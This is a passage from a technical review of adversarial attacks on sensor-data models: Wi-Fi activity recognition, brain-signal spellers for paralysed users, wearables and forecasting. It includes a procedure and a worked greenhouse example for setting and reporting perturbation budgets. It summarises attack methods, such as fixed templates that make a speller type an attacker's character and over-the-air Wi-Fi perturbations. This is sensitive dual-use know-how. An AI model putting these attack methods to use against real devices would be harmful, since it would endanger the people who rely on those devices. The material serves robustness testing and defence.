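The constraints made the perturbation vary gradually over time and across neighbouring frequencies, and follow the natural correlation between antennas. A further penalty discouraged altered inputs that looked unlike real ones. Across all budgets and networks, the constraints cut the attack's average success rate against activity recognition from 53.5% to 27.1% on NTU-Fi and from 75.4% to 19.3% on CSI-Bench.

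Individual networks show the same effect. For BiLSTM on the CSI-Bench activities, the success rate fell from 98.4% to 30.3%, and the time to compute one perturbation rose from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds. For LeNet on the NTU-Fi activities, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 51.2%.

The constraints also weakened perturbations that the attacker computes without access to the target network. Perturbations made for one network and used against another succeeded 8.8% of the time on NTU-Fi activities without constraints and 3.5% with them. On CSI-Bench, the rate fell from 14.4% to 5.0%. Universal perturbations, which apply one fixed pattern to every input, changed 59.1% of activity labels on NTU-Fi without constraints and 30.3% with them. On CSI-Bench, the share fell from 72.3% to 20.5%. The study tested universal perturbations only at 10 dB.

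For identification on CSI-Bench, however, the constraints raised the attack's success rate from 2.2% to 5.4%. The unconstrained attack could have used the same perturbations, so its search must have missed some effective ones.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that unconstrained tests on stored data overstate the danger to real systems. This is plausible, but the size of the difference depends on how well the constraints match a real channel, and the researchers did not transmit anything. They say the next step is to compare against real wireless attacks. They also tested only networks that receive CSI directly, not systems that first convert it into estimates of speed or movement.

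### The robustness of the simplest network

The MLP resisted the white-box attack best, although it receives as many values as the other networks, so the number of inputs alone doesn't determine vulnerability. The MLP has a simple design but is large, with 11.2 to 96 million parameters depending on the dataset. The next table gives success rates for activity recognition. The white-box and transferred figures are averages over the four budgets, and the universal figures are for 10 dB only.

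| Network | White-box, NTU-Fi | White-box, CSI-Bench | Transferred, NTU-Fi | Universal, NTU-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 4.2% | 29.0% | 7.5% | 34.3% |
| LeNet | 45.6% | 50.2% | 8.8% | 26.6% |
| BiLSTM | 33.3% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 46.8% |
| ResNet18 | 57.8% | 63.0% | 6.1% | 57.6% |
| TimeSformer | 60.6% | 45.2% | 4.8% | 58.1% |

The first row casts doubt on the MLP's robustness on NTU-Fi. Perturbations computed for other networks fooled it more often than perturbations computed with full knowledge of it, and a universal perturbation fooled it about eight times as often. An attacker with full knowledge could have used any of those other perturbations, so the white-box attack probably missed more effective perturbations that were available.

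Part of the gap comes from how the budgets were averaged and set. The white-box average includes the weak budgets, and the universal budget depended on the average strength of the signals, so weaker recordings received a relatively stronger perturbation. But the white-box rates for the MLP varied so little (a standard deviation of 2.6 points) that none of the eight combinations of budget and constraint can have exceeded about 11%.

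### Identification and the two defences

The low success rates for identification are hard to compare with those for activity recognition because the benchmark used different attacks on the two tasks. The identification attacks had to make a network mistake one person for a chosen other person, which is harder than producing any wrong label, as Rathore and colleagues found for targeted attacks on the UCR archive. The benchmark therefore does not show how often an attack could make a network fail to recognise someone.

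The results for defended networks call for the same caution. After training on attacked examples, the identification networks for NTU-Fi scored 95.8% without an attack and 99.9% under attack. An attack meant to cause wrong answers should not raise accuracy, so the 99.9% probably includes every attack that missed its target as a correct answer.

After that training, activity recognition accuracy under a 10 dB attack was 36.3% on NTU-Fi and 9.0% on CSI-Bench. The researchers had trained the networks at 20 dB, so the test perturbations had ten times the energy of the training perturbations.

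Their other defence, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. It guarantees mathematically that no perturbation below a certain size can change that answer. On NTU-Fi activities, the guarantee covered 82.1% of inputs, but accuracy under the 10 dB attack was only 28.6%. These results are compatible only if the guarantee covers much smaller perturbations than the attack used. If the average guaranteed energy norm of 0.59 is in standardised units, it corresponds to about 54 dB for an NTU-Fi input, a smaller perturbation than any budget in the benchmark.

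### A perturbation fixed before the signal begins

Zhang and colleagues attacked spellers, no longer needing to see the signal before perturbing it. Spellers let people with severe paralysis type by looking at characters on a screen while electrodes record their brain activity. In one type, the rows and columns of a 36-character grid flash in turn. The recorded voltage rises about 250 to 500 milliseconds after the row or column with the wanted character flashes, and a classifier detects that rise.

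The researchers used earlier recordings of the same person to compute one fixed template that makes a flash look as if it had caused this response. They then added it to test recordings after the flashes for the character they wanted the speller to type. Their ε of 0.5 limits the energy norm of the template in each channel, so it is not comparable with an FGSM budget. Spread over the template's 84 readings, it amounts to a typical change of about 0.055 in standardised units.

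| Person | Flashes per row or column | Correct, no attack | Correct, random noise | Correct, attack | Attacker's character typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 64% | 65% | 7.2% | 82.5% |
| A | 15 | 91% | 92% | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| B | 5 | 79% | 79% | 10.7% | 71.3% |
| B | 15 | 93% | 91% | 4.9% | 90.7% |

Random noise of the same energy had little effect. Repeating the flashes makes the speller more reliable for its user but also gives the attacker more chances to add the template.

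For person A, Zhang and colleagues report a signal-to-perturbation ratio of about 21 dB during the altered stretches and 26 dB over the whole recording. The perturbation is the same in both cases, but it covers only a third of the recording, so averaging its energy over the full length makes it look about 5 dB weaker.

This attack depended on accurate timing, and its success dropped quickly as the researchers delayed the template. Attacks on a second type of speller were less sensitive to delay. Each of that speller's 40 characters flickers at its own frequency, which the speller detects in the brain signal. The attack template contains a weak oscillation at another frequency, and a delay does not change that frequency. At about 25 dB, such templates produced the attacker's character at least 75% of the time for six of eight people, but only 58% and 17% for the other two. The researchers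 had chosen these eight from 35 people because the speller worked best for them.

All these tests used public recordings, so the researchers added the templates to stored data. The templates could be ready in time for a live signal, but the study did not test whether anyone could get them into the electrodes or the amplifier.

### Control over one sensor out of three

An attacker may also have access to only part of the system. *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* (Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, 2022) used recordings of ten people wearing devices on the chest, right wrist and left ankle during 12 activities, such as walking and cycling. The attacker could read and change only the ankle device's data. A neural network trained in advance produced the perturbation from the ankle readings up to that moment, with an ε of 0.3. During training, the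 attacker had to estimate what the other two devices would record.

Kurniawan and colleagues report that changing the ankle data alone could alter the activity that the model recognised. They assumed that the attacker knew the model. The ankle device was also the most informative of the three, since the model trained on it alone had higher precision and recall than the models trained on either of the others. An attacker who controlled only the chest device might achieve less.

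A max-norm budget does not reflect how many values an attacker can change. In the illustration with 500 independent readings and equal weights, an attacker who controls a third of the readings shifts the score a third as far as one who controls them all. At an ε of 0.1, this smaller shift flips about 54% of decisions instead of 97.5%. To get the full effect, the attacker would need an ε of 0.3 on the readings they control.

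### One change for every overlapping window

Forecasting models usually take a sliding window of readings as input. If a model uses the last 96 readings, each reading appears in up to 96 successive windows. FGSM perturbs each window separately, so it may raise the noon temperature in one window and lower it in the next. A tester can make both changes in stored windows, but a real thermometer records only one noon temperature.

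*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, published in February 2026, requires the change to a reading to be the same in every window that contains it. Its attack adds up the gradients from those windows and moves the reading in the direction that raises their total error. FGSM can change the same reading differently in different windows, so the researchers picked one of those changes at random to meet the same requirement. The budget was 10% of each value. The table gives the average increase in mean squared error across four forecasting networks.

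| Data | FGSM, white-box | New attack, white-box | FGSM, transferred | New attack, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 6.1% | 10.9% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Electricity consumption | 8.0% | 25.7% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Road traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The new attack did more damage in every case, but most of the increases were modest. The largest white-box increase was 55.6%, for one network on the electricity consumption data, where the adapted FGSM produced an increase of 8.7%.

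The rule makes the perturbation consistent, but an attacker could still apply it only to an archive, not to a live feed. To choose the change to one reading, the attack uses every window that contains it, the last of which starts with that reading and extends 95 readings beyond it. It also uses the true values that each window should forecast, which extend another 96 readings. For hourly data, the attacker would need to know almost eight days of future readings.

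### A perturbation sent over the air

Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues transmitted their perturbations in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (September 2026). To protect people from surveillance, a Wi-Fi router slightly alters the reference signal that receivers use to estimate the channel, so that a device secretly monitoring the room misreads people's activities.

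Their system, GRAW, has no information about the monitoring model or when its input window begins. It chooses each change from the most recent channel measurements. It was trained to imitate perturbations that the researchers had computed in advance on a substitute model. They computed these from the gradient itself rather than its sign. Because GRAW cannot observe the whole activity, it spreads its changes evenly over time, which also makes it less dependent on the timing of the window.

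Kim and colleagues first tested GRAW on recordings from five environments against seven recognition models. They report that it was the only remote method that reduced the accuracy of all seven to chance. In the worst case, its perturbation had to be 1.9 dB stronger than those of attacks with direct access to the model's input to cause the same fall in accuracy.

They then ran it live between two software-defined radios, which process signals in software. The budget was the ratio of the perturbation's average amplitude to that of the reference signal.

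| Perturbation relative to the reference signal | Effect on activity recognition | Data packets received correctly |
|---|---|---|
| −4 dB | Accuracy fell by more than half | 99.7% |
| −3 dB | Accuracy fell by more than half | 96.3% |

Accuracy fell to the level of guessing at −2 dB. These are strong perturbations. If the decibels follow the usual convention for amplitudes, the change at −4 dB was on average 63% as large as the reference signal. The change did not have to go unnoticed by people, but the budget was limited because a stronger perturbation would have disrupted data traffic, which is the router's main job.

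The averages again hide differences between activities. In tests on recordings at −3 dB, one model's accuracy dropped almost to zero on falls but far less on running.

GRAW also controls the transmitter whose signal the monitoring device relies on, which most attackers would not. An outsider with a separate radio would have to add a signal to someone else's transmission at the right moment. Ordinary Wi-Fi chips do not let even the router's owner change the reference signal, and Kim and colleagues expect that manufacturers would have to build in that feature.

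### Strength at the sensor and epsilon at the model input

The live test at −4 dB corresponds to a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 4 dB, and the strongest budget in the Wi-Fi benchmark was 5 dB. These figures are not directly comparable, because Kim and colleagues measured the perturbation at the transmitter, relative to the reference signal, while Gopalakrishnan and Hailes measured it at the model input, relative to already standardised data.

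Changing the reference signal by 1% changes the receiver's channel estimate by 1%. Suppose the estimated strength at one frequency averages 1, and people's movements make it vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 1% change is then 0.01, which becomes 0.1 after standardisation.

| Change to the reference signal | Ratio at the transmitter | Change in standardised units | Ratio at the model input |
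|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 dB | 0.1 | 20 dB |
| 10% | 20 dB | 1 | 0 dB |
| 63% | 4 dB | 6.3 | −16 dB |

As with gravity in the accelerometer readings, subtracting the training mean removes most of the signal's energy but none of the perturbation's, which lowers the signal-to-perturbation ratio by 20 dB in this example. A perturbation like the one in the live test would then reach the model with about 40 times the energy of the movement signal, whereas the benchmark's strongest budget allows about a third of the signal's energy.

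The difference depends on the room as well as the equipment. If people moved less and the standard deviation were 0.05, the same 1% change would give an ε of 0.2. Smoothing lowers ε by an amount that depends on how quickly the perturbation changes. Even a single device therefore has no fixed conversion between the perturbation's strength at the sensor and ε at the model input.

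## How to choose and report the budget

The right budget depends on the purpose of the test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists three purposes: preparing for an attacker, finding a system's worst case, and measuring progress in machine learning. A tester who expects an attacker needs a budget based on what would reveal the attacker. A tester worried about ordinary sensor errors needs one based on the size of those errors, and a tester comparing models needs the budget that other researchers used.

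Attacks are useful even when nobody would want to mislead the system, because they search directly for rare failures that random testing can miss. For example, a model that fails on one random input in a billion has a better than 99.9% chance of passing a million random trials.

### Three ways to set epsilon

**A conventional value**, such as 8/255 for photographs, allows comparison with published results. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also argues that norm limits in general are useful because they are precise enough to study and because a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. But two results with the same ε are comparable only if the data, scaling, norm and attack also match. Papernot and colleagues warn that high accuracy may only reflect a weak implementation of the attack. They advise comparing results only within one major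 version of their software, because they start a new one whenever a bug fix changes published accuracy figures.

A conventional value also does not guarantee that the altered input still resembles the original. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked 399 people to label small images. Some saw unaltered images, some saw images altered to fool a network, and others saw images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well.

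| Limit on the change | Correct labels, unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% of pixels, handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Energy norm of 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Max norm of 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last two columns differ greatly although the changes are about the same size, so the norm alone did not determine what people saw. Sharif and colleagues took their budget of 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues, whose data had a different scale, so the two budgets probably allow changes of different sizes.

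**A budget based on precision or noise** requires only a datasheet or a short recording, and it doesn't depend on what people can see. It suits a worst-case test because the sensor already produces errors of that size. Tanay and Griffin call the use of quantisation to justify the max norm "reasonable but arbitrary", since people also respond to how many values change. Many changes below the noise floor can also add up in a model and in an automatic check. Replacing a sensor with a quieter one would shrink the budget and make the same model look more robust.

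**A budget based on a stated observer** supports a claim that others can test, such as that a particular check misses 90% of altered recordings. But this kind of budget is expensive to set and applies narrowly. Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether people detect a change depends on how long they look and how motivated they are, so a limit measured with one group may not hold for another.

Real attackers may also have no need to hide their changes, and an observer-based budget doesn't cover such attacks. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream a boxing match and crop or re-film it to evade automatic detection. Their viewers gladly tolerate the altered picture. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers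 had used simple methods such as cropping and blurring. Similarly, someone who wants a thermostat to misread a room's temperature can put a warm hand on the thermometer.

A tester can measure accuracy at many budgets and mark the noise floor, the observer's limit and the conventional value on one curve, rather than picking only one of these values. Only the observer's limit supports a claim that a change would go unnoticed.

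### A procedure for a robustness test

1. **Name the observer and the test.** State the false-alarm rate and the highest detection rate that counts as a pass. Do this before running any attack, because a tester who has seen the results can choose the limit that gives the preferred answer.
2. **Measure the noise on each channel.** Keep the measured quantity constant and use the same sensor settings as in normal operation. With 50 independent readings, the estimated standard deviation is accurate to about ±20%. With 800, it is accurate to about ±5%.
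3. **Find the largest change that passes the test.** Use perturbations from the attacks in the study, because observers respond to shape as well as size.
4. **Convert that limit to model units for each channel.** For standardised data, divide it by the channel's standard deviation in the training data. Give channels that the attacker cannot change a budget of zero. On/off channels need their own rule, since NIST notes that attacks designed for continuous data can produce impossible inputs elsewhere.
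5. **Sweep ε on a logarithmic scale.** Start below the limit and double the budget until accuracy reaches the level of guessing or worse.

Seven budgets, each double the last, cover the range from a quarter of the limit to 16 times it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends raising the budget until the attack always succeeds. An attack with an unlimited budget can turn the input into a real example of another class, so one that still fails is faulty.

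### Controls

Each control below separates a property of the model from a fault in the test.

| Control | Warning sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs of equal size | Accuracy falls as far as under FGSM | The size of the change does the damage, not its direction |
| Iterative attack at the same budget | It succeeds less often than FGSM | The iterative attack has too few steps or a poor step size |
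| Comparison of the model's input before and after | The change is smaller than intended | Clipping, rounding or smoothing removed part of it |
| Attack that does not use gradients | It changes labels that gradient attacks could not | The gradients are misleading |

One set of random signs per recording is enough to estimate the average effect of random changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per example to look for any that the attack missed.

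For the iterative attack, it recommends doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising, and trying at least ten random starting points. The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent are nearly identical, so running both adds little, and a second attack that works differently is more informative.

The input comparison should use the values that reach the model's first layer. Suppose the tester adds ±0.30 mV to each reading in a voltage channel, with independent signs, but the values reaching the first layer typically change by only 0.13 mV. Averaging over five readings would produce this reduction. The tester should then compute the gradient through the averaging step, so that the attack accounts for it.

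### Why surviving FGSM does not establish robustness

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Goodfellow co-wrote, says FGSM was never meant to be a strong test and should never be the only attack used. If FGSM changes a predicted label, the model is vulnerable at that budget, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

The attack may fail because the gradient is useless, a problem called gradient masking. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes it as a defence that leaves the attacker without a useful gradient but doesn't make the decision boundary secure. This can happen by accident with sensor data, for example if the code rounds every temperature to the nearest 0.01 °C before passing it to the model. The rounded value doesn't change between steps, so the software computes a gradient of zero for every reading, and FGSM changes nothing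 at any ε. The tester can avoid this by rounding as usual when computing the model's output but ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient.

Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a model appears more robust against a stronger attacker. The results for the simplest network in the Wi-Fi benchmark are an example. Gilmer and colleagues also count 18 proposed defences that three follow-up studies found less robust than reported.

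Label leaking can also make a model look robust. FGSM normally uses the correct label to compute the signs, so the perturbation may contain a clue to that label. Suppose the attack raises the early readings and lowers the late ones whenever the correct label is "dry", and does the reverse for "moist". A model trained on such examples can learn to predict the label from this pattern. Its accuracy may then be higher under FGSM than on unaltered data, which is a clear warning sign. To check for leaking, the tester can compute the signs from the model's own prediction, so that the perturbation contains no information about the correct label beyond what the unaltered input provides.

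### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A greenhouse company uses a model to decide whether a tomato plant is dry. A device on the plant records leaf temperature, soil moisture and the plant's surface voltage once a minute. The model receives two hours of these readings in standardised form, 360 in total.

The observer is an automatic check that compares the device with a duplicate on the same plant. The attacker can alter only the original device, whose data the model uses. The check flags a window if any of the 360 differences exceeds 3.8 standard deviations, which happens in 5% of unaltered windows. The company decides that a change passes if the check flags at most 10% of altered windows.

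The tester records 800 readings per channel under constant conditions. If the noise follows a bell curve, the difference between two identical devices' readings has a standard deviation √2 times that of one device's noise. Changing every reading by half of one device's standard deviation then raises the share of flagged windows to about 10%, so the budget's limit is half a standard deviation.

| Channel | Noise, with 95% margin | Limit | Standard deviation in training data | ε at the limit |
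|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf temperature | 0.040 ± 0.002 °C | 0.020 °C | 2.0 °C | 0.010 |
| Soil moisture | 0.20 ± 0.01 percentage points | 0.10 points | 4.0 points | 0.025 |
| Plant voltage | 0.60 ± 0.03 mV | 0.30 mV | 10 mV | 0.030 |

A single ε of 0.03 would move the temperature by 0.06 °C, three times its limit. The limits also depend on the check used, and the energy test described earlier would lower them to slightly less than a quarter of the noise.

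The tester then multiplies all three limits by the same factor and attacks 400 test windows, each from a different plant. Half the plants are dry, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the last column, a window counts as correct only if no attack at that budget or a smaller one produced a wrong label.

| Multiple of the limit | Flagged by the check | Accuracy, random signs | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, iterative attack | Accuracy, worst result per window |
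|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| ¼ | 5% | 94% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| ½ | 6% | 94% | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 10% | 94% | 86% | 84% | 83% |
| 2 | 30% | 93% | 74% | 69% | 67% |
| 4 | 95% | 93% | 52% | 41% | 39% |
| 8 | 100% | 92% | 31% | 9% | 8% |
| 16 | 100% | 89% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Random perturbations as large as the budget allows have almost no effect, so the damage comes from the choice of signs. At the largest budget, the model's accuracy under FGSM rises from 31% to 38% because the single step overshoots, while the iterative attack makes every remaining correct prediction wrong.

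With 400 windows, the 83% has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 86%. If several windows came from the same plant, the interval would be wider, and the tester should resample whole plants to estimate it.

Misclassifying a dry plant as moist leaves it without water, while misclassifying a moist plant as dry gives it water it does not need. The next table shows counts of the 376 windows that the model originally classified correctly, grouped by the smallest tested budget at which any attack changed the decision.

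| Smallest multiple that changed the decision | "Dry" became "moist" | "Moist" became "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 3 | 1 |
| ½ | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 22 | 6 |
| 2 | 45 | 19 |
| 4 | 60 | 52 |
| 8 | 42 | 82 |
| 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Total | 190 | 186 |

Within the limit, the attacks changed 35 of the 190 correct "dry" decisions (18%, 95% interval 14% to 25%) but only 9 of the 186 correct "moist" decisions (5%, 95% interval 3% to 9%). The overall accuracy of 83% does not show this difference.

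Each multiple in the table is an upper bound on the smallest multiple that would change the decision. A decision that changed at 2 but not at 1 might have changed at 1.3, and a better attack might have changed it at 0.8.

### What to report

The company could summarise its result: "We changed each reading by at most half the sensor noise (0.02 °C, 0.10 percentage points of soil moisture and 0.30 mV). Our duplicate-device check would flag 10% of windows altered this way, compared with 5% of unaltered ones. Accuracy fell from 94% to 83% when we used the strongest of three attacks on each window."

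For someone else to repeat the test, the full report also needs:

- the noise, scaling constants and budget for each channel, with units and sensor settings
- the norm, the clipping limits and the point in the pipeline where the tester made the change
- the number of steps, step size and starting points of each attack, and whether it used correct or predicted labels
- the software version, the code and, if possible, the trained model
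- the number of independent recordings and the accuracy without an attack
- the largest and the root-mean-square change that actually reached the model

Reporting the measured change is necessary because an attack's name can be ambiguous. For example, the FGSM formula printed in the report by Papernot and colleagues multiplies ε by the gradient and leaves out the sign function. Someone who followed that formula would change each reading by a different amount, and ε would no longer be the largest change.

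*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends taking the worst result across attacks for each example, as in the worst-result column. If one attack breaks half the windows and another breaks the other half, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but no window withstands both.

### The budget for adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the original and on the attacked input:

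$$\tilde J = \tfrac{1}{2}J(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac{1}{2}J\big(\theta,\;x+\epsilon\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\;y\big)$$

Here ε sets which nearby inputs the model should give the same label. Its upper limit is therefore the largest change that leaves the correct label unchanged, whether or not an observer would notice it. In the earlier example of a machine with two states, an ε of 0.1 erased the average difference between them, so no model could do what training at that budget requires. Sharif and colleagues similarly warn that too large a budget may lead a network to classify inputs differently from people.

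NIST notes that adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unaltered data, so some loss is likely even with a suitable budget. The greenhouse company could train separate models at one, two and four times the observer's limit and compare them on validation data. It could then run the same full sweep on the chosen model, since testing only at the training budget would miss failures at other perturbation sizes.

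Training with FGSM also risks catastrophic overfitting, the failure mentioned earlier in connection with overshooting. According to Teymourian and colleagues, accuracy under an iterative attack can drop to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data). *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast training methods, calls it a central obstacle for these methods.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step projected gradient descent fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. In a repeat run, Pan saved the network every 100 batches (a batch is the small group of images used for one update of the weights).

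| | Before the collapse | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under the ten-step attack | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the directions of the training attack and the iterative attack | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Training looked successful when judged only by accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy under a weak iterative attack with three steps of 2/255 was also misleading, rising to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the network. Three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255 from its starting point, less than the training budget.

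Researchers still disagree about the cause of the collapse. Pan attributes it to a drift in the weights that hardly affects the training loss. Along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, the loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but accuracy under the ten-step attack fell by 69–77% of its starting value. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a trigger pattern. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the network forgetting features that several classes share.

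Researchers have also proposed many remedies. Teymourian and colleagues list random starting points for FGSM, larger random noise, and a penalty that keeps gradients aligned within the budget. One method in the *FastAT Benchmark* removes label information during training. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under the ten-step attack drops sharply on validation data. Pan's training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without this reset and in none with it. The reset did not fix plain FGSM training because the running average drifted too.

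Pan's experiments used only images, so the collapse may be slower, faster or less common with sensor data. Anyone training a sensor model with FGSM can check for it by running an iterative attack with at least ten steps on validation data after every epoch. Saving the weights each time preserves a version from before any collapse.
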